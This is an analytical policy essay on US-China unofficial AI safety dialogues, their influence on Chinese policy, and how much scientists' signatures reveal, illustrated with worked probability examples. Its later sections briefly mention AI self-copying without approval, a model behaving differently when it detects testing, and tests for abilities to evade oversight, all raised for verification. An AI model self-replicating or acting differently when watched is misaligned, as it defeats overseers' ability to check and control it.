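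The scholars who wrote about delivery workers were also asking for less than a scientist who wants to delay a powerful model. They wanted a few clauses added to a rule that was coming anyway, and they had public outrage on their side. The scientist is asking an industry to stop, with no injured workers to point to. Economic arguments also shape the rules. The April 2023 draft on generative AI required chatbots' training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which may have been impossible, and the version issued that July was much less restrictive.

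### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the best-documented case of experts from the talks getting something they wanted. It debuted at a side event of the French government's AI summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history for the Carnegie Endowment from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

The idea of a state institute for AI safety came to China from abroad. The British and American governments announced the first such institutes in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit, which China attended. In June 2024 the US-based physicist Max Tegmark spoke on a panel at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, and several of the Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea of a Chinese institute.

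Several groups then tried to become that institute. New organisations opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese counterpart. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that gave a slightly different name. There was no official announcement for months. The body that appeared in Paris was a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing academy and CAICT, so the government did not have to choose one group over the others.

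This fits the semi-autonomous expert view well, because the idea was circulating publicly at least eight months before the launch and its promoters are known. The scramble counts against the spokesman view, since a government that had planned an institute from the start would not normally leave rivals to build websites for it.

The main rival explanation is that Beijing simply wanted to be included in international discussions. Singer and colleagues themselves think this was probably the government's chief reason for backing the network, and by the Paris summit ten jurisdictions had launched such institutes. But that motive does not explain whom China chose to represent it. China could have sent an office of the industry ministry. Instead it chose people who had been saying for years that advanced AI might be hard to control. France and India did not mention that risk when they announced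 their institutes that January.

The launch document also echoes a phrase from the talks. In March 2024 the IDAIS signatories in Beijing had asked for levers to stem the "distribution and operation of dangerous models". Eleven months later the Chinese text of the launch document called for the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models (遏制危险模型分发和运营的手段). The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the wording probably came through the hosts of the launch, Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's in Shanghai. The phrase had moved from an unofficial statement into a document that a state-backed body presented to foreigners, but it had not entered Chinese law.

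CnAISDA has impressive founders but limited powers. Its main job is to represent China in discussions abroad. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to be only in English. Fu wrote that China had set up the network "with government support", but did not say which department provided that support. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency.

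The two names also differ in that the English one puts safety before development and the Chinese one (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first. Singer and colleagues suspect an effort to stress safety to foreigners and growth at home. But the Chinese name follows convention, because "development and security" is a stock pair in Party language, always in that order, and the Chinese word for security also means safety. Somebody therefore adjusted only the English name for its audience.

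The Carnegie study calls for some caution, because people who helped build an institution like to describe it as their own achievement, and one of the study's three authors convenes Track II dialogues. The case for influence is still strong, but limited. Experts with foreign contacts got an institution and a platform but no authority over Chinese models. More than a year later, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that Beijing still had no agency with clear power to assess the risks of the most advanced models.

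### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not make such decisions on its own. In mid-2026, Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China.

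Andrew Forrest gave some of the credit to the Brookings and CISS glossary. The timing makes this possible, since those talks had been running for five years.

But the United States had adopted the principle two years earlier, when its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. In November 2023, the South China Morning Post had reported that Biden and Xi were about to announce a similar commitment in San Francisco, but they did not. Governments were already discussing the idea, so Chinese diplomats could have learned all they needed to know about it from American diplomats.

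Colin Kahl's career makes it even harder to tell which side influenced the other. He ran the Pentagon's policy office when it produced the 2022 review, and by 2024 he was leading the American team in the Brookings talks. Chinese participants who heard him explain human control were hearing American government policy from one of the people responsible for it. If the talks helped, it may have been by carrying an official American position to Beijing. Critics accuse the Chinese delegation of similarly bringing Beijing's official positions to the Americans.

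Beijing also gave up very little by agreeing. No leader who guards control of nuclear weapons as closely as Xi does would want a computer to decide whether to use them. The talks may still have helped in ways that leave few traces, for instance by letting Chinese experts assure their ministry that the American phrase was not a trap. Unless a Chinese official describes how the decision was made, it will remain unclear whether the talks influenced it.

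The principle has since broadened, at least by one American account. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Sun Chenghao of CISS had proposed extending human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems earlier that year, so in this case the unofficial proposal came first.

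This deserves little weight. Diplomats have debated human control of weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, and people other than Sun could have proposed the next step. Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The commitment, as Bessent worded it, also requires almost nothing new, because no country launches a major operation without involving a human somewhere.

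### Safety promises by 17 companies

At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to write safety frameworks setting the levels of risk at which they would have to act. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. Two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed around the Paris summit in February 2025.

China also produced its own version. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and CAICT has a leading role in it. Singer and colleagues regard the commitments as a good example of China adopting a foreign idea because it suited China's own interests.

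The unofficial talks can be linked to these promises, but only weakly. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing two months before his company signed in Seoul. The Beijing meeting may well have made him more willing to make a public promise. That would explain one company's signature, but not why the industry alliance then collected signatures from 17 companies.

The Seoul summit explains the Chinese commitments better than IDAIS does. Governments organised the summit, and any Chinese official could copy the resulting text. American companies had been publishing such frameworks since 2023. CAICT already tested models and worked with the alliance's members, so it had reason to write a Chinese version and could do so without help from IDAIS. The two CAICT staff members who signed an IDAIS statement did so in July 2025, seven months after the commitments came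 out.

A company that belongs to an alliance under a ministry's guidance may also find it hard to refuse to sign. The 17 signatures show that the ministry was content with the text, but less about what DeepSeek's engineers believe. This case is good evidence that foreign ideas about AI safety reach Chinese industry, but weak evidence that scientists' unofficial talks brought them there.

### The Third Plenum and the Politburo

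The most authoritative Chinese texts on AI risk come from the Party's leadership. In July 2024, the Central Committee's Third Plenum set economic and social goals for the next five years, including "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer and colleagues call this the Party's most prominent endorsement of AI safety up to then.

Several facts count against linking the plenum's goal to the meeting IDAIS scientists had held with Chinese officials in Beijing four months before. The Party had already begun drafting the document in December 2023. The plenum listed the goal alongside other matters of public safety, such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and did not specify which AI risks it meant. An official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, which were not what the scientists had been warning about. A senior official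 in Jiangsu province later wrote in the *People's Daily* that China should research "frontier safety technology" and keep large models controllable, but the article shows only how one official understood the phrase.

China had been regulating algorithms since 2021, so its leaders could also have made a general promise to supervise AI without foreign inspiration. The evidence that ideas from the talks influenced the plenum is weak.

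It is harder to tell whether the talks influenced the Politburo's study session in April 2025, which was only the second it had devoted to AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues thought Xi's speech at the session might show that the CnAISDA group was influencing the leadership.

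The timing suggests possible influence. Two months earlier, the CnAISDA launch document had proposed early warnings for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. It had also called for AI to be "safe, controllable, and reliable", and the Politburo used the same three adjectives in a different order. But the State Council's AI plan of 2017 had already used these words together, and the scientists had borrowed them from the government. Chinese officials also routinely use the terms "warning" and "emergency response" for floods and epidemics.

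It is also hard to say who would have conveyed the talks' ideas to the Politburo. Zheng Nanning, who briefed it, had not yet warned in public about losing control of AI. He could have been passing on colleagues' worries, since China's top computer scientists tend to know one another. Or the leadership could have reached its own conclusions after DeepSeek's success in January, after which the company's founder met both the premier and Xi. Once China had models near the front of the field, an accident might start in a Chinese laboratory, and the Politburo would have to deal with it. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true, so it remains unclear whether the talks influenced the April session.

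### Geneva, May 2024

The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Brookings and CISS teams had met at least nine times by then, so the meeting was the place to see whether years of unofficial talks had changed how Beijing approached the subject.

The foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led China's delegation, according to Geopolitechs. Officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator played supporting roles. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the meeting as a way to steady its whole relationship with the United States, much as it had once used climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

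The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, above all the export controls on chips. The talks produced no joint statement or joint project, though both governments described the tone as constructive.

The complaint about chips matters most here because the IDAIS statements from that period don't mention export controls. Chinese officials and scientists were therefore raising different subjects with foreigners in the same year, which is evidence against the idea that the scientists set the government's agenda.

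Asia Society blames the failure of the Geneva channel mainly on the people each side sent. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, and neither government had an institution with both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. This "expertise-authority gap" affects Washington as much as Beijing. In the US, the centre that tests models cannot block their release, and the agencies with national security powers were not designed to test them.

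The explanation is persuasive, although a better delegation might also have quarrelled about chips. It also suggests one reason ideas from Track II talks fail to reach Chinese policy. An expert at Tsinghua can persuade a diplomat that loss of control of AI is a serious danger, but the diplomat may have no colleague responsible for addressing it.

The published accounts of the Geneva meeting contain no trace of the five years' work, but one meeting is not a fair test of it, particularly a first meeting at which each side wanted its grievances on record. CISS does research for the foreign ministry, which led in Geneva, and may have helped it prepare in ways that no public summary would show.

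### Who represents China in the official dialogue

Chinese scholars took part in unofficial talks on the digital economy organized by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. In October 2025, the delegations to those talks recommended a government dialogue on loss of control of AI. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI.

The new dialogue only partly resembles what they asked for. They wanted it kept apart from the usual pressures of the US-China relationship, but it began within trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026 Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the AI discussion in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Four days later China's commerce ministry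 confirmed that this first dialogue on AI had taken place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the words of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The delegations had also wanted leading laboratories to take part. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed arrangements for reporting incidents did not include private companies.

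Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model is a strong rival explanation for the dialogue itself. In May, Treasury Secretary Bessent described the model as a sudden jump in power and said he wanted a protocol with China to keep such models away from non-state groups. He did not need a recommendation from a Track II meeting to pursue talks over that worry, and neither did the Chinese government if the same model alarmed it.

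He Lifeng is the only Chinese delegate named in accounts of the New York meeting, and he is not a Track II participant. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Beijing would spend a month deciding which ministry officials to send, and that it wanted technical rather than political talks. Technical officials may well have attended with him. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, spoke at a conference in Xi'an that August (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Sun would be an obvious choice for the delegation, but no public account says he was at the New York meeting.

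Sun Chenghao of CISS appeared in the news about New York as an outside commentator. He told Lim and Kok that the American proposal for reporting AI incidents could become the first US-China mechanism made for AI crises. He said it would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, and could work even without strategic trust. The American side looks similar. Its named delegates include Bessent and Greer, who are serving officials from the treasury and trade offices, but not Kahl or his colleagues from the Brookings talks.

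Unofficial participants may still have had some effect on the agenda. After the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, talked to core Track II participants and to people on the Chinese negotiating side. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the resulting article, lists three subjects for the next round, due in November. It says the governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. Second, they should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Third, they should connect the AI talks to wider US-China exchanges and let more countries be heard.

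The proposal on definitions closely resembles the glossary of AI risks that the CISS and Brookings teams had begun in February 2025. But negotiators on any technical subject tend to begin with definitions, and Chinese regulators like to sort risks into classes and grades in any industry. According to Bessent, the Americans made the proposal on incident reporting. Sun's list of requirements for a hotline overlaps a good deal with Yuyuan Tantian's. This may be because CISS scholars were among the unnamed people Yuyuan Tantian interviewed, or because everyone who thinks about a hotline ends up with much the same list.

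In late September, the two governments confirmed a channel for AI incidents and the plan for a November round, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. Shortly before Trump's trip to Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue there would include sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government seems to have named the Chinese participants since.

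Testing is the subject most likely to bring people from the unofficial talks into the official ones, because governments that want to compare tests need people who run them. In China, many of those people work at CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing academy, all members of CnAISDA. Including the Beijing academy in an official delegation would be awkward because it is on the US Entity List. CAICT would be easy to include, but it is the industry ministry's own testing body and would probably be invited even if its staff had never joined the unofficial talks. The inclusion of Zeng Yi or a scholar from CISS would be stronger evidence that those talks had influenced who was chosen.

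## What an agreement between scientists is worth

If Professor Lin and a professor from Berkeley sign a statement in Geneva that no AI system should copy itself without human approval, neither the Chinese nor the American government has promised anything. The statement may still be useful. Readers can learn from it how serious the danger is, or what a government intends. The signatories can use it to persuade officials, and diplomats can borrow its wording for official talks.

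Lin's ties to the state help with some of these uses and hinder others. Someone who wants to know whether self-copying AI is dangerous needs a signatory who understands the technology and would refuse to sign if the evidence were poor, while predicting what Beijing will do requires one who would refuse if Beijing objected.

Unofficial remarks sometimes precede an official move. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the official AI dialogue to resume, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, and in May the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold one. An American who had taken Zhao's remark as a hint from Beijing would have been right but would have learned little from it, because Beijing had long wanted such a dialogue, as McGuire points out in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*.

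Guest and colleagues think a public statement signed by both sides has a particular advantage in persuading governments. Each country may neglect safety because it assumes the other will, and a joint statement gives both some reason to doubt this. Founders Pledge thinks the strongest case for funding such talks is that they draw officials' attention to a danger. It adds that embarrassment helps, since a delegation that keeps coming without research while the other brings long reports may start some research of its own. But Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) warns that policymakers can co-opt "independent" experts, reframe what they say, or blame them.

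Scientists' wording has become official policy before. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Guest and colleagues recount that the US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted recommendations from the meeting's summary statement. The Institutes paid for much of the research, so they could enforce the rules by withholding grants. The largest AI companies pay for their own research, so no funder can enforce rules on them in this way.

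Founders Pledge calls this kind of drafting a "diplomatic subsidy", because outside experts do work for which diplomats lack the time or the knowledge. Whether Lin speaks for herself matters little here, as long as the text is good and an official uses it. In 2026, the Brookings talks led to a report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state groups, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted the official talks to cover the same subject.

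### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on what the speaker gains or loses. Such statements can still be informative, as Farrell and Rabin explain in *Cheap Talk* (1996). In their example, a company has a demanding job and an easy one, and does not know how able an applicant called Sally is. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she will tell the truth, and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to be able, and the company learns nothing.

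Often the speaker wants to exaggerate a little but not too much. A vague claim can then be believable where an exact one is not. If the company believed exact scores, Sally would add a few points to hers. But if she can only choose between "average" and "excellent", she may well answer honestly, because claiming to be excellent might get her a job she cannot do. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the vaguer a believable claim has to be.

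On this reasoning, Chinese and American participants should be most believable about terrorists who want help with a biological weapon, because neither government wants the terrorists to succeed. They should be least believable about limits on the most advanced models, since each country gains if only the other slows down. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the extreme case, in which a speaker's words carry no information because the speaker wants the same response from the listener whatever the truth is. If Chinese scientists would urge Americans to slow down whether or not AI was dangerous, Americans could ignore the advice.

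A costly signal is a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off, either at once or if they later break a promise. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs by spending in advance, for example to mobilise troops. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek added installment costs, which the sender must bear later whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender bears at the start but can partly recover, depending on what they do afterwards. In Quek's experiments, all four made the sender more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

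CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives examples from AI. A government or company can publicly commit to testing models, build test facilities, account for the chips in its data centres year after year, or invest in models that are easier to interpret.

If a professor risks her next travel permit by signing an agreement, her signature is good evidence that she means it. But it is almost no evidence of the Chinese government's intentions, because the government has given up nothing and can ignore her.

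Even a sacrifice by the state may reveal little about its intentions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from being left alone until it had the advantage, so it would willingly make the same sacrifice to look harmless. A new Chinese test centre would be similarly hard to interpret, because a government that planned to cross a red line would also want to know what its models could do.

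Patell and Guest classify private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk. They still see some use in regular meetings, because a government's intentions can change and a promise made last year may need renewing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the reasoning works and are not estimates of what Beijing would do.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would honour a red line against self-copying AI. A group of Chinese scientists then signs a statement supporting the red line. How much she should change her estimate depends on how much more likely the scientists were to sign if Beijing would honour the red line than if it would not.

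If the scientists are spokesmen, they might sign with probability 0.9 if Beijing would honour the red line and 0.6 if it would not, since a government that means to ignore a red line may still like the publicity. In 100 such cases, Beijing would honour the red line in 30, and the scientists would sign in 27 of those. They would also sign in 42 of the other 70. Beijing would honour the red line in 27 of the 69 cases where the scientists sign, so the official should raise her estimate from 30% to 39%.

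If the scientists are a sanctioned channel, they mostly raise ideas that the government is seriously considering, so the probabilities of signing might be 0.8 and 0.2, and the same calculation gives 63%. If they are experts who make up their own minds, they might sign with probability 0.7 whatever Beijing intends, so the estimate stays at 30%.

| Who signs | Chance of signing if Beijing would honour the red line | Chance of signing if it would not | Official's estimate after a signature | Official's estimate after a refusal |
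|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spokesmen | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% | 10% |
| Sanctioned channel | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% | 10% |
| Independent experts | 0.7 | 0.7 | 30% | 30% |

The last column shows that the official can learn more from spokesmen's refusal to sign than from their signature, because spokesmen sign most things.

The results reverse if the official asks whether self-copying AI is dangerous. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 50%, and independent experts would have an 80% chance of signing if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it is not. Their signature then raises her estimate to 73%. A signature from spokesmen who sign on instructions, whatever the science, leaves it at 50%.

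An independent scientist's signature is therefore better evidence about AI, because it reflects the scientist's honest opinion, but worse evidence about what the Chinese government will do. It is a mistake to praise the same signature on both grounds.

Chinese officials can make this calculation about American signatures. American professors sign such statements whatever the White House thinks, so Beijing learns almost nothing about American policy from their signatures. In September 2026 President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A Chinese official who had relied on Western signatures under an agreed red line as a guide to American policy would have been badly misled.

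### Changing the numbers

Different probabilities give quite different results. If Beijing hardly ever lets its spokesmen sign something it doesn't intend to carry out, so that the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, their signature raises the estimate from 30% to 79%, a larger increase than for the sanctioned channel. If the government uses the channel to float ideas it has no intention of adopting, and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the estimate rises only to 36%. The official therefore needs to know how often these people sign things that their government later ignores, and the labels "spokesman" and "channel" are only a rough guide to that.

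Independent experts may also reveal something about the state if they avoid statements that would annoy it. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, their signature raises the estimate to about 38%, so self-censorship makes them slightly more useful to someone trying to understand Beijing's views.

The effect of a signature also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who gives Beijing a 10% chance of honouring the red line would go up to 14% if the signatories were the spokesmen in the table, and to 31% if they were the sanctioned channel. An official usually does not know which kind of signatory she is dealing with. If she starts at 30% and thinks the three kinds in the table are equally likely, a signature raises her estimate to 41%.

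Experts' independence from the state is not enough to make their agreement strong evidence that the danger is real. Experts who sign because the other signatories are famous, or because refusing would be rude, might sign with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.7 if it is not. Their signature would then raise the official's confidence that the danger is real only from 50% to 53%. Spokesmen's signatures could be stronger evidence if their government told them to sign because it had seen alarming results in its own laboratories.

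An extra signature is useful only if the signer formed their own judgment. If a second expert reached the same view from separate evidence, the official could raise her confidence from 73% to 88%, but she should barely raise it if he had read the same three papers as the first. Most Chinese and Western AI scientists read the same papers, so 40 signatures are much weaker evidence than 40 separate investigations would be.

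### The case against the talks

The most serious criticism is that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology. McGuire led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council. In the spring of 2026 he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and argued that Chinese leaders worried more about falling further behind than about dangerous models. He would restrict any official dialogue to safety while tightening export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, cites trade agreements to argue that China accepts the benefits of a deal and uses its power to prevent enforcement.

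The Chinese complaints about chips at the 2024 Geneva meeting support McGuire. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also supports him to some extent, because Xiao suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, which would suit Beijing. But she also faults Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which left the Americans to shape the discussion. This criticism is mild, but a spokesman would have had no reason to include it.

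People who favour talks disagree about chip export controls. Singer supports an official dialogue but would reject any deal that eased the controls in return for Chinese safety promises. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who calls the controls "an act of aggression" and would consider trading them for a safety pact. It also quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks openly trying to hold China back will make technical talks harder. Anthropic wants tighter controls so that American companies feel less pressure to release models quickly, though it would also gain from weaker Chinese competitors.

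MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, doubts that Beijing wants American chips as much as this argument assumes, because relying on them would give Washington a weakness to exploit at any time. If so, Beijing has less reason to trade safety promises for them. But it could want to stop relying on American chips eventually and still want them now. The professors have no chips to offer, so a bad bargain over export controls could only come out of the official talks, though a joint statement from the professors might make such a bargain look more respectable.

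*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping chips, open-source policy and access to American models off the official agenda. Each country would take its own safety measures and tell the other what it has learned, without demanding concessions in return. The proposal is modeled on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, for which the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

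This approach avoids a bad bargain and requires little trust. But it can't help when each country would slow down only if the other did, which is the situation the stricter red lines are meant to address.

Another worry is that participants will give away know-how, because some safety methods also make AI more useful. Founders Pledge gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Guest and colleagues describe a subtler problem. Several times, they had seen people who heard how dangerous AI might become react partly by wanting their own side to build it faster.

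IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* suggests subjects that should be fairly safe: red lines, each country's experience of regulation, and how an accident might unfold. Participants can discuss these without explaining how to build a stronger model. But a Chinese engineer limited to general principles will not tell an American much about how a particular company behaves.

Defenders of dialogue reply that Americans learn from it too. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was defending official talks, but her point also applies to unofficial ones. Even when a delegation recites prepared statements, Americans can learn something from whom its members defer to. Founders Pledge suggests noticing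 whether they respect or ignore an eminent safety scientist. Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese security official who read that would have good reason to restrict what professors may say.

The third danger is that an agreement can give false comfort. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons ban of the 1970s, and a senior Soviet scientist gave Pugwash some credit for the ban. The Soviet Union then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to Founders Pledge, Ken Alibek, who later defected, wrote that the Soviets were sure the Americans were cheating too, although they had no concrete evidence. Governments had signed that treaty, and a statement by scientists has less force.

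Vague wording makes false comfort more likely. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. The agreement did not last, and Kimmel observes that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Hotlines can also give false comfort. When an American defence secretary tried to use one during the 2023 balloon crisis, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

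Organisers can guard against some of this. Founders Pledge recommends warning participants that their counterparts may report everything, debriefing them afterwards about which claims to believe, and comparing what Chinese delegates say in different dialogues. It also suggests asking, "how do I know what you say is true?" These precautions help against exaggeration and planted stories, but not much when a professor is sincere and the government later changes its position.

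Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the familiar Chinese suspicion of containment extends to the talks. Dong of CISS is also suspicious of their vocabulary, arguing that "safety case" and similar terms have become tools of American industrial policy. Several of her Tsinghua colleagues signed the scientists' statement from Venice, which asks developers for safety cases.

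### Checking instead of trusting

McGuire thinks an AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology, and some of them with existing hardware.

An agreement's worth depends heavily on what it forbids. Patell and Guest point out that a country making promises about its AI would have to show that its known systems are safe and that it has no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Mechanisms built into chips to enforce limits may need several more years of development.

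A red line against self-copying is therefore hard to check, because inspectors would have to examine how individual models behave. A limit on the computation used to train a model is easier to check, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal by researchers at MIRI, would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of training and track AI chips to enforce the cap. The researchers rely so heavily on verification because they assume that the parties do not trust each other.

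Inspections can change an estimate more than signatures can. Using invented numbers again, suppose that a China unwilling to honour the red line would break it within a year, and that inspectors would catch four violations in five and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing after a year, an official who started out 30% confident that China would honour the red line should now be 68% confident. That is higher than her estimate after any signature in the table, and she can reach it without knowing who sent the scientists.

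Some Chinese scholars want this kind of checking. Dong writes that it is a mistake to wait for trust to be rebuilt before cooperating, and that checks on AI must be as adversarial as those in arms control. They must also be continuous, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. But an article by a Tsinghua professor is weak evidence of whether Beijing would let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

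More of the people who build AI in the West now support preparing for a possible slowdown. On 28 July 2026, leading figures at the main AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. IFP, a Washington think tank, says more than 1,300 company employees backed the request, and recommends using the official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. But Lee notes that when Trump and Xi agreed on that dialogue in September, neither agreed to slow anything down. Scientists could meanwhile build and test the tools in case the governments change their minds.

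### Making a statement more informative

Organisers cannot make a professor's signature bind a state, but they can make it easier to interpret. One simple way is to agree on a Chinese text and publish it in China. Words such as "controllable" can mean different things in Beijing and Washington, as Kimmel points out, and the signatories would have to choose a meaning when they agreed on the Chinese wording. A participant in unofficial talks, writing in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, was also struck by how differently the two sides understand "AI safety".

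Publishing an agreement in China also exposes its Chinese signatories to their own officials. They will be less willing to sign anything Beijing opposes, so their signatures are better evidence of what Beijing will tolerate. But they may also drop a warning they believe in. An organiser who mainly wants to know how dangerous AI is might do better with a private survey.

Repeating a demand makes it more credible because the scientist risks something each time. A scientist who signs a statement in Venice and never mentions the subject again has risked very little. If she repeats the demand to a ministry committee, then to a Chinese company that would have to obey it, and again after the official attitude has changed, readers can be much surer that she means it. The same test applies to an American who signs a statement on red lines abroad and is later called to testify before Congress about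 a company that funds her laboratory.

Publishing signatories' names lets readers check what they wrote earlier and whether one person with several posts accounts for several institutions. Guest and colleagues are undecided about doing so, since anonymity protects people from political attack. The Johnson administration, for example, avoided Pugwash for fear of seeming to deal with communist stooges. But secrecy can discredit a meeting. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, invited journalists and thought their presence made the recommendations more legitimate. Guest and colleagues suggest a compromise in which organisers name only some participants, say that the list is partial, and keep private who said what.

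A statement could also show how strongly people support its parts by letting signatories put their names only to the recommendations they care about. Guest and colleagues suggest that a public summary mention questions on which the group has not agreed. This is worth doing because, as the worked example showed, a refusal can be more informative than a signature. The summary need not say who refused, though in a small delegation people may guess.

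The most useful addition to a red line is a test. People who agree that "AI must not copy itself without approval" can still disagree about what counts as copying and who approved it. A test can specify the model, the computer it runs on, the instructions it receives and the result that counts as crossing the line. The Fudan University experiments on self-copying are an example. IAPS thinks scientists can safely share the technical details of tests for abilities that would help an AI system evade oversight.

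If a laboratory in California repeats the Fudan test and gets the same result, Americans will have learned something about the model that holds whether or not a ministry approved the Chinese team's trip. They still won't know whether Beijing would stop a Chinese company from releasing the model.
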